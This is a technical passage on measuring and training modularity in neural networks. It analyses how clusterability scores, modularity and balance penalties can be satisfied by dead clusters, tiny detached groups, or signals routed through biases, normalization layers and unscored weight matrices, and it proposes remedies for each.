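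Dead clusters are a bigger problem for the within-cluster fraction $C$ when researchers fix the clusters in advance. Take again a matrix of 64 by 64 weights with four clusters of 16 neurons on each side, and suppose only the 256 weights inside the first cluster are nonzero. All the squared weight is then inside clusters, so $C=1$, the same as for a matrix with four working blocks. Ablation distinguishes the two networks, because in the first, switching off the live cluster ruins every job and switching off any other changes nothing.

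Training on $C$ neither causes this collapse nor resists it. With $S$ for the sum of all squared weights in the matrix, the derivative of $C$ with respect to a weight $w$ inside a cluster is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w}=\frac{2w(1-C)}{S}$$

The derivative is proportional to $w$, so a gradient step on $C$ enlarges all the weights inside clusters by the same percentage. A block that starts with a tenth of another block's weight stays at a tenth. If the task doesn't use a block, ordinary weight decay can shrink it to zero without lowering $C$. The image classifier that Golechha and colleagues trained did not end up in this state, because different clusters mattered for ships and for trucks.

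The loophole also exists for objectives that measure activity instead of weights. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) train recurrent networks to solve a task while minimizing the mutual information between two groups of neurons. Mutual information measures how much knowing one group's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's. It is zero if one group's activity never changes, so a dead group minimizes that part of the objective. Only the task can prevent this, and it can do so only if solving it requires both groups.

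### Detached groups and the eigenvalue penalty

The eigenvalue penalty doesn't use fixed clusters, but tiny groups can satisfy it. The penalty relies on the rule that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces of the graph, and the proof of that rule shows why tiny groups are enough. Von Luxburg proves the rule for the Laplacian $D-A$, and *Robust spectral clustering using LASSO regularization* (2020) states it for the normalized versions as well.

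Suppose every neuron has at least one edge, and let $f$ be an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Then $(D-A)f=0$, and multiplying by $f$ from the left gives

$$0=f^\top(D-A)f=\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so every term is zero. This means $f_i = f_j$ whenever an edge joins neurons $i$ and $j$, so $f$ has a single value on each connected piece of the graph. Conversely, any $f$ with a single value on each piece solves the equation, because neuron $i$'s entry in $(D-A)f$ is $\sum_j A_{ij}(f_i-f_j)$. The solutions therefore have one free number per piece. The normalized Laplacian has the same eigenvalues as a symmetric matrix, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces. Since no eigenvalue is negative, the $k$th smallest is zero exactly when there are at least $k$ pieces.

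The proof does not use the size of the pieces, so it holds for one large piece and $k-1$ pairs of neurons as well as for $k$ equal parts.

Filan and colleagues tested their penalty on a network with 49 inputs (images of 7 by 7 pixels), three hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs, or 251 neurons in total. Suppose that three corner pixels are blank in every image, and that each connects only to its own neuron in the first hidden layer, which has no other connections. The graph then consists of three pairs and a main piece with the other 245 neurons. Because there are four separate pieces, the second, third and fourth eigenvalues are all zero, so the penalty is at its minimum. The main piece lacks only the three blank pixels and three of the 192 hidden neurons, and it can be as interconnected as before.

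The normalization that blocks rescaling doesn't prevent this. It even preserves the pairs, because after every step it resets the single weight in each pair to $\sqrt2$. If the weights into each of the other neurons are equal in size, the three pairs hold about 0.2% of the total volume.

Measuring the n-cut with more clusters than the penalty covers gives some protection. Filan and colleagues use 12 clusters, so the three pairs would contribute three terms of zero, but the main piece would still have to be divided into nine clusters. Building the graph from path strengths gives more protection, because every edge then lies on a path from an input to an output, and every detached piece must contain at least one of each. In a classifier, a detached piece would therefore have to compute the score of at least one class from its own inputs. The pairs with blank pixels would disappear from the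 graph.

Researchers also use near-zero eigenvalues to detect modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes the sign of four modules as a fourth eigenvalue near 0 and a fifth near 1. One large, densely connected group and three tiny ones would produce the same pattern. The paper also shows the weight matrices sorted by cluster, where such an imbalance would be visible.

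### Two halves against 98% and 2%

A network made of two disconnected clusters gets the same $C$ whether each cluster has half of the total volume or one has 98% and the other 2%. No edges connect the clusters in either case, so the n-cut and the second eigenvalue are 0 and $C$ is 1.

Graph modularity does distinguish them. If no edges cross, and $s_c$ is cluster $c$'s share of the volume, the formula for $Q$ reduces to

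$$Q=1-\sum_c s_c^2$$

This is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50 for the halves and 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0004) = 0.039 for the unequal split.

The *effective number of clusters* expresses the same difference in a more readable unit. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, calculate it as the exponential of the entropy of the cluster sizes:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c\Big)$$

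With $k$ equal clusters, it is exactly $k$. As one cluster comes to dominate, it falls towards 1.

| Shares of volume, no edges between clusters | n-cut | $C$ | $Q$ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 98% and 2% | 0 | 1 | 0.039 | 1.10 |
| 89% and eleven clusters of 1% | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 1.84 |

The last network has 12 perfectly separated clusters, but for most purposes it has fewer than two.

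Lange and colleagues define $s_c$ as cluster $c$'s share of the neurons, whereas the table uses its share of the volume. The choice matters when clusters are dead. For the matrix with one live block and three dead ones, the effective number of clusters is 4 by neurons and 1 by volume.

Volume, however, depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose the 2% cluster consists of one input, one hidden neuron and one output, joined by two weights of 1. Its volume is then 4, and the other cluster's is 196. Multiplying the small cluster's incoming weight by 98 and dividing its outgoing weight by 98 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it raises the cluster's volume to 196, $Q$ from 0.039 to 0.50, and the effective number from 1.10 to 2. Measures of balance therefore need the same normalization as the scores.

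Neither $Q$ nor the effective number shows whether a small cluster is useless. A detached cluster with 2% of the volume would be useful to a developer if it contained a narrow subject they wanted to remove from the model, but $Q$ would still be only 0.039. The effective number is most useful next to the n-cut or $C$, as a reason to check what the small clusters do.

### What else affects graph modularity

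Using $Q$ as the main score would expose the 98/2 split, but $Q$ has faults of its own. The best known is the *resolution limit*, which Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, identified: the partition with the highest $Q$ can merge small clusters even when they are unmistakably separate. Consider two clusters $a$ and $b$ with edge strength $E_{ab}$ between them. The formula for $Q$ shows that merging them raises $Q$ whenever

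$$E_{ab}>\frac{\mathrm{vol}(a)\,\mathrm{vol}(b)}{2m}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the graph's total edge strength $m$ grows, so whether two clusters count as one depends on unrelated weights elsewhere in the network.

The standard illustration is a ring of groups, each fully connected inside and joined to its neighbours by single edges. With 30 groups of five nodes, the graph has 330 edges, 300 of them inside groups. Treating each group as a cluster gives $Q$ = 300/330 − 1/30 = 0.876. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises $Q$ to 315/330 − 1/15 = 0.888, even though it describes the graph less well. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) gives a rule of thumb that a cluster is too small to resolve if it has fewer internal edges than the square root of half the total number of edges. Each group in the ring has 10 internal edges, which is below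 the threshold of about 12.8.

Maximizing $Q$ could therefore hide a small, real module of a neural network inside a larger cluster, and the risk grows with the size of the network. Some versions of $Q$ have an adjustable resolution, but *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) tested them on graphs with known clusters and often found no setting that recovered those clusters.

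The chance model in $Q$ is also a problem, because it allows an edge between any two nodes, while most pairs of neurons in a layered network can't be connected. A network with six layers of equal width, and weights of the same size between all neighbouring layers, has no structure beyond its layers. If the first three layers form one cluster and the last three form the other, four of the five weight matrices lie inside clusters and one lies between them, so $Q$ = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The n-cut is also low, at 0.4. A positive $Q$ is therefore no evidence of modules until someone has compared it with the value for an unstructured network of the same shape. Lange and colleagues also doubt that this chance model is right for groups of neurons with similar functions.

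The highest possible $Q$ also depends on the number of clusters. It is 0.50 for two detached halves and 0.92 for 12 equal detached parts. Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* that $Q$ values are only comparable between graphs with the same degree distribution.

### Why spectral clustering returns small groups

A small group of nodes can distort a score even if it is still connected to the rest of the graph. Spectral clustering on sparse graphs often returns one huge cluster and several with only a few nodes. Zhang and Rohe's *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance* (2018) attributes this to *dangling sets*, small trees of nodes connected to the rest of the graph by one edge.

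A dangling set with $g$ nodes has $g-1$ internal edges. Each of these adds 2 to its volume, and the edge to the rest of the graph adds 1. The fraction of its volume that leaves it, called its *conductance*, is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2(g-1)+1}=\frac{1}{2g-1}$$

The n-cut divides by volume so that cutting off a single neuron scores badly, but this protection weakens quickly as the group grows. A lone neuron has a conductance of 1, while a dangling set of six has a conductance of 1/11, or about 0.09. When a graph really is divided into two equal blocks, with nodes four times as likely to be connected within a block as between blocks, each block has a conductance of about 0.2. Cutting off the six neurons therefore scores better than separating the blocks.

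Zhang and Rohe prove that in random graphs where a fixed fraction of the nodes has few connections, the expected number of dangling sets of any given size grows in proportion to the number of nodes. They also show that if the rest of the graph is large enough, the Laplacian has at least half as many eigenvalues below $1/(g-1)$ as there are dangling sets with $g$ nodes. An algorithm that uses only the $k$ smallest eigenvalues can easily miss the real division, because those eigenvalues may all come from dangling sets.

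Their theorem assumes that edges form independently, which isn't true of a trained network. Pruned networks are also often denser than the graphs it describes. In the perceptrons of Filan and colleagues, with layers of 256 neurons and 90% of the weights removed, a neuron in a middle layer keeps about 50 connections on average. Dangling sets are therefore more likely on the periphery of such a network, among neurons or pixels that contribute little to the task, or after much heavier pruning. Filan and colleagues did see near-zero n-cuts from small, effectively disconnected groups in some ordinary training runs.

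The remedy that Zhang and Rohe analyse is to add a weak edge between every pair of nodes before clustering. With $N$ nodes, each added edge has strength $\tau/N$, where the analyst chooses $\tau$. For a set $X$ of $|X|$ nodes, the conductance then becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{cut}(X)+\frac{\tau}{N}|X|(N-|X|)}{\mathrm{vol}(X)+\tau|X|}$$

where $\mathrm{cut}(X)$ is the original edge strength leaving the set. The added edges hardly affect the core of the graph, where connections are already plentiful, but they overwhelm a small group with few edges.

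In a graph of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 10, the rule of thumb that Zhang and Rohe use gives $\tau = 10$. Without the weak edges, a dangling set of six nodes has a conductance of 0.09, and half of the graph, with a fifth of its volume leaving it, has a conductance of 0.20. Adding the weak edges raises the dangling set's conductance to (1 + 59.6)/(11 + 60) = 0.85 and the half's to (1,000 + 2,500)/(5,000 + 5,000) = 0.35, so the real division now has the lower conductance.

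In a neural network, the weak edges would exist only in the calculation, and they would also join neurons in the same layer, which the network never connects. They would give even a dead neuron some volume, which would solve the 0/0 problem. If Filan and colleagues computed their penalty on such a graph, with $\tau$ equal to the average degree, each of the three pairs with blank pixels would have a conductance of about 0.92 instead of 0, so detaching those pairs would no longer satisfy the penalty.

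Zhang and Rohe compared plain and regularized spectral clustering on 37 real graphs, including social networks and road networks. They hid half of the edges, divided each graph in two using the rest, and checked the division on the hidden edges. Plain spectral clustering typically cut off groups of a few hundred nodes or fewer, while the regularized version found groups with thousands. The plain version had lower conductance on the visible edges, but its small group sometimes had no internal edges among the hidden ones, because the small groups were produced by chance in which edges were visible.

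With the regularized score, however, two disconnected halves score 0.25 instead of 0 when $\tau$ equals the average degree, and a small but genuine module will look worse than it is. Zhang and Rohe derive bounds on $\tau$ within which regularization discounts the periphery and keeps the core, but they concede that these are hard to apply in practice. It may be best to use the weak edges to find a partition and then report its ordinary n-cut, much as Zhang and Rohe evaluate all their partitions on the original graph.

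### Penalties for unbalanced clusters

Researchers who train neural networks to cluster graphs have encountered the same degenerate solutions. They start with a fixed graph, such as a citation graph, and train a network to assign the graph's nodes to clusters, whereas clusterability training changes the graph itself. Two of their penalties are natural candidates for use in clusterability training.

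Bianchi, Grattarola and Alippi (2019), in *Spectral Clustering with Graph Neural Networks for Graph Pooling*, introduced the first as part of a method called MinCutPool. Let $S$ be a table with one row per node and one column per cluster, where each row contains the node's degrees of membership and adds up to 1. MinCutPool minimizes

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S^\top AS)}{\mathrm{Tr}(S^\top DS)}+\left\|\frac{S^\top S}{\|S^\top S\|_F}-\frac{I_k}{\sqrt k}\right\|_F$$

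where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and $I_k$ is the identity matrix. (Bianchi and colleagues first normalize $A$ by the degrees.) The first term rewards edge strength inside clusters. It reaches its best value, −1, if all nodes are in one cluster, and also if every node belongs equally to all clusters. The second term, the *orthogonality term*, is there to penalize these solutions. It is zero only if every node belongs to one cluster and all clusters have the same number of nodes.

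Balance depends heavily on the second term. *Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the first term's denominator is constant, which is exactly true if each node belongs to a single cluster. The first term then measures an ordinary cut, without dividing by each cluster's own volume, which is what makes the n-cut resistant to tiny clusters.

Tsitsulin and colleagues proposed the second penalty for their method DMoN. They maximize $Q$ and add a *collapse penalty*, which for clusters with $n_1,\dots,n_k$ of the $n$ nodes is

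$$\frac{\sqrt k}{n}\sqrt{n_1^2+\dots+n_k^2}-1$$

The penalty is zero for clusters of equal size and $\sqrt k-1$ if one cluster holds everything. Tsitsulin and colleagues describe the range as 0 to 1, but their formula gives a maximum of 0.41 for two clusters and 2.46 for 12, so the penalty becomes harsher as the number of clusters grows.

The table gives all four terms for two clusters, assuming each cluster's share of nodes equals its share of volume. In the first two rows, no edges connect the clusters. Lower is better in every column.

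| Assignment | MinCutPool: cut term | MinCutPool: orthogonality | DMoN: $-Q$ | DMoN: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 98% and 2% | −1 | 0.75 | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| All nodes in one cluster | −1 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Every node half in each cluster | −1 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods rank the equal halves first. The collapse penalty alone would not detect the last row, because membership there is balanced, even though it is meaningless. But $Q$ is also zero in that row, so its overall result is worse than that of the halves.

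Papers disagree about how well the orthogonality term works. Bianchi and colleagues write that MinCutPool never gave degenerate solutions in practice, partly because the main task discourages them. *Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* reports that training sometimes failed to reduce the term and ended in a degenerate clustering. Tsitsulin and colleagues found the opposite problem on a citation graph, where the term dominated training so strongly that the cut became worse than random. The collapse penalty is milder, and a follow-up, *Deep Modularity Networks with Diversity-Preserving Regularization* (2025), still uses it as the main control on cluster size.

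### What balance leaves open

Both penalties count nodes, which makes them useless for clusterability training with fixed, equal blocks. They are zero whatever the weights are, so their gradient is also zero. The network with one live block and three dead ones incurs neither penalty.

Replacing neuron counts with volumes would fix this. The collapse penalty for the same network would then be $\sqrt4-1=1$. A simpler rule would reject any solution in which a cluster has less than, say, 10% of the volume. Either rule excludes the 98/2 split, provided the weights are on a standard scale. But a cluster can still meet the minimum with useless neurons, such as ones that read only blank pixels, or that feed only into one another and never reach an output. Normalization makes this easier, since it gives a useless neuron an incoming weight vector of the same length as a useful one's. Path strengths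 solve this problem only for neurons without a route to an output.

Rossigneux and Haroun measure balance by use instead. They divide a layer into modules, and for each input they keep only the module with the strongest response and set the others to zero. Without a counterweight, a few modules tend to take over, because a module that responds slightly more strongly receives more examples, learns more from them and then responds more strongly still. If one of $k$ equal modules ends up with every input, the layer has only about $1/k$ of its capacity left. Their training objective therefore includes a term that maximizes the entropy of the modules' average use. This entropy is the logarithm of an effective number of clusters, calculated from shares of use rather than shares of neurons. A dead module lowers this entropy regardless of how many neurons or weights the module has.

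Even balanced use doesn't show that modules have separate functions. Two copies of the same module could each handle half of the inputs, and the entropy would be maximal. The measure is also only appropriate if the functions are needed about equally often. If one text in a hundred deals with cyberattacks, a module devoted to them should be active about 1% of the time, but a balance term would push other material into it.

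Equal module sizes can also be the wrong target. In a variant of their method, Rossigneux and Haroun let the modules compete for a fixed total width. In one run with a layer of 512 neurons and four modules, one module became dominant, but the others survived. Across their experiments, letting the widths vary hardly changed accuracy, and the choice of module was consistently more informative about an image's class than with equal widths.

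## Proof by construction: signals that bypass the scored weights

A clusterability score can penalize only the edges it includes, and it penalizes weak edges less than strong ones. In the networks below, every cluster does useful work and the clusters depend on each other, but the signals between them travel along routes that the score either represents as weak edges or leaves out. Biases, normalization layers and weight matrices left out of the score all make this possible. Training on the score weakens the direct connections between clusters but does not discourage the use of these other routes.

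These networks are also constructed examples. None of the papers discussed here documents a network trained for clusterability that relies on such a bypass, and neither Filan and colleagues nor Golechha and colleagues test for one. However, ordinary trained networks contain some of what a bypass requires.

### A bias that keeps a neuron switched on

A bias is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input, but it can keep a ReLU neuron permanently on. If a neuron's total is positive for every input, the ReLU passes that total on unchanged.

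Suppose that $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and belongs to one cluster, while the neuron $h$ belongs to another:

$$h=\max(0,\;0.01x+b),\qquad b=\sqrt{1.9999}\approx1.414$$

The total never falls below 1.40, so $h$ always equals $0.01x+b$. The next neuron, in the same cluster as $h$, multiplies this by 100, and its own bias subtracts the constant $100b\approx141.4$:

$$100h-100b=x$$

The signal has crossed the cluster boundary exactly, over an edge of strength 0.01. The neuron also satisfies Algorithm 2, the rule that Filan and colleagues use to block rescaling. The bias counts towards the required length of $\sqrt2$, and $0.01^2+b^2=2$, so the rule changes neither the weight nor the bias.

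A complete network needs four hidden neurons:

$$p_1=\max(0,\;x_1+1),\qquad q_1=\max(0,\;0.01x_2+b)$$

$$p_2=\max(0,\;x_2+1),\qquad q_2=\max(0,\;0.01x_1+b)$$

$$y_1=p_1+100q_1-(1+100b),\qquad y_2=-p_2+100q_2+(1-100b)$$

The constants cancel, so $y_1=x_1+x_2$ and $y_2=x_1-x_2$, and each output depends equally on both inputs. If one cluster holds everything with index 1 and the other holds everything with index 2, only the two edges of strength 0.01 cross between them. The n-cut is therefore 0.0002, and $C$ is 0.9999 for the first matrix and 1 for the second. Deleting those two edges removes one of the two terms from each output, leaving $y_1=x_1$ and $y_2=-x_2$.

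The network computes the same function if $q_1$ and $q_2$ also use an incoming weight of 1, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, with the output biases adjusted to match. The n-cut is then 0.5, and $C$ for the first matrix is 0.5. All hidden neurons satisfy the rule in both versions.

If the neuron after $h$ is hidden rather than an output, the rule applies to it too. Its incoming weight of 100 and its bias of −141.4 form a vector of length 173.2. The rule shrinks them to 0.82 and −1.15 and makes the neuron's outgoing weights 122 times as large. Like any leftover scale, this factor ends up in the last weight matrix, and the crossing edge stays at 0.01.

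Weight decay heavily penalizes large weights and biases in the last layer. With a penalty of 0.00005 times the sum of their squares, the last layer of the four-neuron network would add 3.0 to the loss. For comparison, a classifier that guesses among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3. A milder version, with crossing weights of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 10, has a penalty of 0.03 and still has an n-cut of only 0.017.

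### Remedies for always-on neurons

The simplest remedy is to exclude biases from the length in Algorithm 2. The rule then increases the crossing weights from 0.01 to $\sqrt2$ and reduces the outgoing weights from 100 to 0.71. This raises the n-cut of the four-neuron network from 0.0002 to 0.67.

Another option is to penalize biases. In the hidden layers, the penalty would have to apply to biases alone, because Algorithm 2 fixes the combined sum of squares of each neuron's incoming weights and bias at 2. It would also discourage biases that have a legitimate use, such as setting the threshold at which a neuron responds.

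Golechha and colleagues take the stricter approach of removing all biases from their small MLP and CNN. Without biases, multiplying every input to a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies all its outputs by the same number. This doesn't change which class an image classifier scores highest, but other tasks may need outputs that don't scale with the input.

A technique from network compression can be used to keep the biases. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen et al., 2019) describes how to move part of a large bias into the next layer. If subtracting a constant $c$ from a neuron's total leaves it positive for almost all inputs, the neuron's output falls by exactly $c$ on those inputs, and the next layer's biases can make up the difference. For $h$, the largest safe value of $c$ is $b-0.01$, which leaves an incoming weight of 0.01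 and a bias of 0.01. Algorithm 2 then multiplies both by 100 and divides the outgoing weight by 100, so all three become 1, as in the plain version of the network, whose n-cut is 0.5.

Nagel and colleagues' work on storing networks with less numerical precision also shows that almost-always-on neurons occur in practice. Their method shifts a bias only if a channel's average total is more than three standard deviations above zero. If the totals follow a normal distribution, such a channel is on for at least 99.865% of inputs. Some channels in MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones, must have met this condition, because the shift changed the network's accuracy from 71.70% to 71.57% at full precision and from 69.91% to 70.92% at 8-bit precision. Nobody trained this network for clusterability, and the experiment doesn't show whether those channels carried signals between clusters.

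The path strengths described earlier also reveal $h$. The edge from $x$ has a strength of $1\cdot0.01\cdot100=1$, because the calculation includes the large outgoing weight. The calculation must include only paths that start at an input. Adding paths that start at a bias strengthens the edges inside the clusters so much that the n-cut of the four-neuron network drops from 0.5 to 0.014.

### Hiding a signal without a bias

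Cutting out biases doesn't fully close this route, because an ordinary signal inside a cluster can also keep a neuron on. Let $x_1$ always be at least 0.01, like the brightness of a pixel that is never black, and let $x_2$ again lie between −1 and 1. Then

$$\max(0,\;\sqrt2\,x_1+0.01x_2)-\max(0,\;\sqrt2\,x_1)=0.01x_2$$

Both neurons are in the cluster of $x_1$ and have outgoing weights of 100 and −100. Their weighted outputs sum to exactly $x_2$, which again enters through an edge of weight 0.01. The first two remedies don't help, because the neurons have no biases to remove and their incoming weight vectors both have a length of almost exactly $\sqrt2$. Path strengths also fail, because they add up absolute values and so give each contribution from $x_1$ a strength of 141, even though the two contributions cancel.

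Removing the always-on neurons from the calculation does work. Such a neuron is linear, so direct edges from its inputs to its outputs can replace it. Each direct edge gets the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, and products that join the same two neurons are added with their signs. In this example, the contributions from $x_1$ cancel to 0 and the edge from $x_2$ gets a weight of 1. In the four-neuron network, this removes all the hidden neurons and connects the inputs directly to the outputs with four weights of size 1. The n-cut is then 1, as it should be for two outputs that use both inputs equally.

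Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, use the same idea to make networks smaller without changing their function on any valid input. They call a neuron "stably active" if it is on for every valid input and "stably inactive" if it is off for all of them. Proving either is hard because the proof has to cover every possible image, including those outside the dataset. A single counterexample can disprove either, so they run the training data through the network first and use an optimization solver only on the neurons that were always on or always off. For a clusterability score, running a large dataset would usually be enough without a proof.

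Serra and colleagues could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections this way from classifiers for handwritten digits. They had trained these networks with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, mild enough not to reduce accuracy. The 20% includes neurons that are always off, so it is an upper limit on how many always-on neurons the method removed. It excludes neurons that are on for some kinds of input and off for others. Those can carry a hidden signal part of the time, and removing always-on neurons from the graph won't reveal it.

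### Batch normalization

Many networks contain layers that rescale activations, so the size of a weight may not reflect its effect. *Batch normalization*, common in image classifiers, treats each neuron or channel separately. It takes the neuron's total, subtracts the average over a batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$.

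Batch normalization makes the overall scale of a neuron's incoming weights irrelevant. Dividing them all by 100 also divides the standard deviation of the neuron's summed input by 100, so the normalized values stay the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A penalty on raw weights could therefore shrink any neuron's incoming edges with almost no effect on the network's output. Filan and colleagues avoid this in their convolutional networks by dividing each weight by the standard deviation and multiplying it by $\gamma$ before they build the graph. This correction is exact for a finished network, which normalizes with fixed averages instead of those of the current batch.

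But folding the gain into the edges doesn't prevent always-on neurons. Suppose a neuron has a single incoming weight of 1 and its total has a standard deviation of 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 0.005 and $\beta$ is $\sqrt2$, the folded edge has a strength of 0.01 and the neuron is always on for an input between −1 and 1, much like $h$ above. These neurons are easy to find using only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. By the check that Nagel and colleagues use, a neuron is almost always on if $\beta-3\gamma$ is positive.

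### Layer and RMS normalization

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, normalize differently. For each input, they divide all the activations in a layer by a single number computed from those activations. In *RMS normalization*, this number is their root mean square. *Layer normalization* first subtracts their mean, then divides by their standard deviation. In both cases, each activation affects all the others, even if no edge connects them.

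Let one cluster contain the activation $a$ and another the activation $b$. With gains $g_a$ and $g_b$, RMS normalization computes

$$(a,\,b)\;\to\;\left(\frac{g_a\,a}{r},\;\frac{g_b\,b}{r}\right),\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{a^2+b^2}{2}}$$

Suppose both gains are 1 and $b$ is fixed at 1 before normalization. If $a=1$, then $r=1$ and $b$ stays at 1. If $a=7$, then $r=\sqrt{50/2}=5$ and $b$ becomes 0.2. The second cluster therefore carries information about the first, even though the n-cut may be 0 and $C$ may be 1. If $s$ is the normalized value of $b$, then $a^2=2/s^2-1$, so later neurons in the second cluster can in principle compute the size of $a$, but not its sign.

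Folding the gains into the next layer's weights, as with batch normalization, doesn't remove this link. The gains are the same for every input, so they can be folded in exactly, but $r$ changes from one input to the next. A fixed weight that replaced the division would have to be 1 for the first input above and 0.2 for the second. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the mean subtraction, gains and shifts can move into neighbouring layers, but the network still has to do the division for each input. The paper adds that the division lets each component affect almost every later one.

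In a wide layer, a single neuron usually has little influence on the divisor. If a layer has 768 activations of size 1 and one of them rises to 7, the others fall by only 3%. A whole cluster can have much more influence. If a quarter of the activations rise to 7, the rest fall from 1 to 0.28, regardless of the layer's width. A single neuron can also have a large effect if its output is large enough. Raising one of the 768 activations to 50 roughly halves the others.

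Language models contain neurons that do something close to this. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) named them *entropy neurons*. Activating one greatly increased the divisor in the final normalization, which made the model's predictions less confident but hardly changed the ranking of possible next words.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. After its final normalization, a transformer multiplies its activations by an *unembedding matrix*, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the small version of GPT-2, this matrix gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the 768 directions the activations can take. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. Their outputs therefore have almost no direct effect on the scores, but they are large enough to increase the normalization's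 divisor, which shrinks everything else.

To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and recorded the change in the loss, then repeated the test with the divisor frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect, meaning the change in loss that remained with the divisor frozen, was only a small fraction of the total. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, including the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2.

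This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce neurons that work mainly through normalization. But entropy neurons adjust the model's overall confidence, which is a much simpler signal than one cluster would need to send another to share a computation. It is unknown whether a clusterability penalty would push networks to send more complex signals through normalization.

### Normalization and ablation

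The shared divisor also complicates ablation. In the example with $a=7$ and $b=1$, switching off $a$ raises the normalized value of $b$ from 0.2 to 1.41. The second cluster could then perform its job worse because of this sevenfold change in scale, even if that job never used anything the first cluster computed.

The change in scale can also hide damage. When Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, the divisor often fell, which amplified the remaining contributions to the correct token's score. Suppose that score is 15 and a head contributes 0.3 to it. If removing the head makes everything else 2% larger, the score recovers almost the full 0.3 and the head looks useless. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for perhaps 30% of the apparent self-repair. For one head in a small model, on the tokens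 where it mattered most, replacing its output with zeros lowered the divisor every time, and replacing it with the head's output on another text lowered the divisor 91% of the time.

Golechha and colleagues switch off clusters in language models by setting them to zero, so their results may include such changes in scale. One control is to run each ablation twice, once normally and once with every normalization divisor frozen at its value in the intact network. A large difference between the two runs would show that normalization links the clusters.

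Baroni and colleagues also removed the division from GPT-2 models by replacing the divisor with a fixed average, one normalization layer at a time, and training the model further after each replacement. On text similar to the training data, the largest model's loss was only 0.03 higher than that of a model with the same extra training and its normalization intact. Switching off the three strongest entropy neurons in a medium-sized model no longer had any effect, which confirms that they had worked through the division. However, the procedure made the models overconfident, and training sometimes failed when gradients grew out of control.

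To keep training stable, Baroni and colleagues also penalized differences in the divisor between positions in a text. A similar penalty might help in clusterability training, because a divisor that never changes can't carry a signal. Normalizing each cluster separately would also keep each cluster's activations out of the others' divisors. Golechha and colleagues avoid the problem in their small transformer, which has no layer normalization, but not in the pretrained language models they fine-tune.

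### Weight matrices outside the score

Signals can bypass a score most directly through weights it doesn't cover. Golechha and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional layer, two fully connected layers of 64 neurons each, and an output layer. They scored the 64 by 64 matrix between the two fully connected layers, which has 4,096 weights, or about 1.5% of the network listed in their table of settings. The matrix before it connects 4,096 inputs to 64 neurons and has 262,144 weights, or about 98% of the network.

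We can infer very little about the rest of the network from a perfect score on that matrix. Suppose the scored matrix is the identity. The incoming activations have already passed through a ReLU, so none is negative, and the second layer copies the first. Every nonzero weight joins a neuron to its own copy, so $C=1$ for any division into matching blocks. The network computes exactly what it would without the scored layer. Any classifier with one layer fewer can therefore be given a perfect score by adding this layer, even if every hidden neuron uses the whole image and contributes to every class.

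Scoring the whole network would reveal this. Golechha and colleagues also used a handwritten-digit MLP with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs. If the weight matrix between the hidden layers is the identity and all other weights have size 1, the n-cut of the full weight graph with four evenly divided clusters is 3.0, the value for a network with no cluster structure.

The paper also miscounts the connections that the score penalizes. It gives 1,024 connections between clusters, or 0.37% of the classifier's 271,424 parameters. But four equal clusters divide a 64 by 64 matrix into 16 blocks of 256 weights, of which four lie inside clusters. That leaves 3,072 weights between clusters, and 1,024 is the number inside them. The penalized share is therefore 1.1%. (The layers in the table of settings add up to only 267,312 parameters. The missing 4,112 would match another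 64 by 64 matrix and 16 biases, so the table may omit a layer.)

The count matters because Golechha and colleagues use it to argue that smaller circuits in their clustered network reflect a real reorganization, not just the loss of penalized weights. The circuits in the unclustered network had about 61% more parameters on average. Losing all 3,072 penalized weights could explain that gap only if the clustered circuits had no more than about 5,000 parameters, under 2% of the network. With the paper's count, the limit would be about 1,700. The argument still works if the circuits have many more than 5,000 parameters, but by a smaller margin than the paper suggests.

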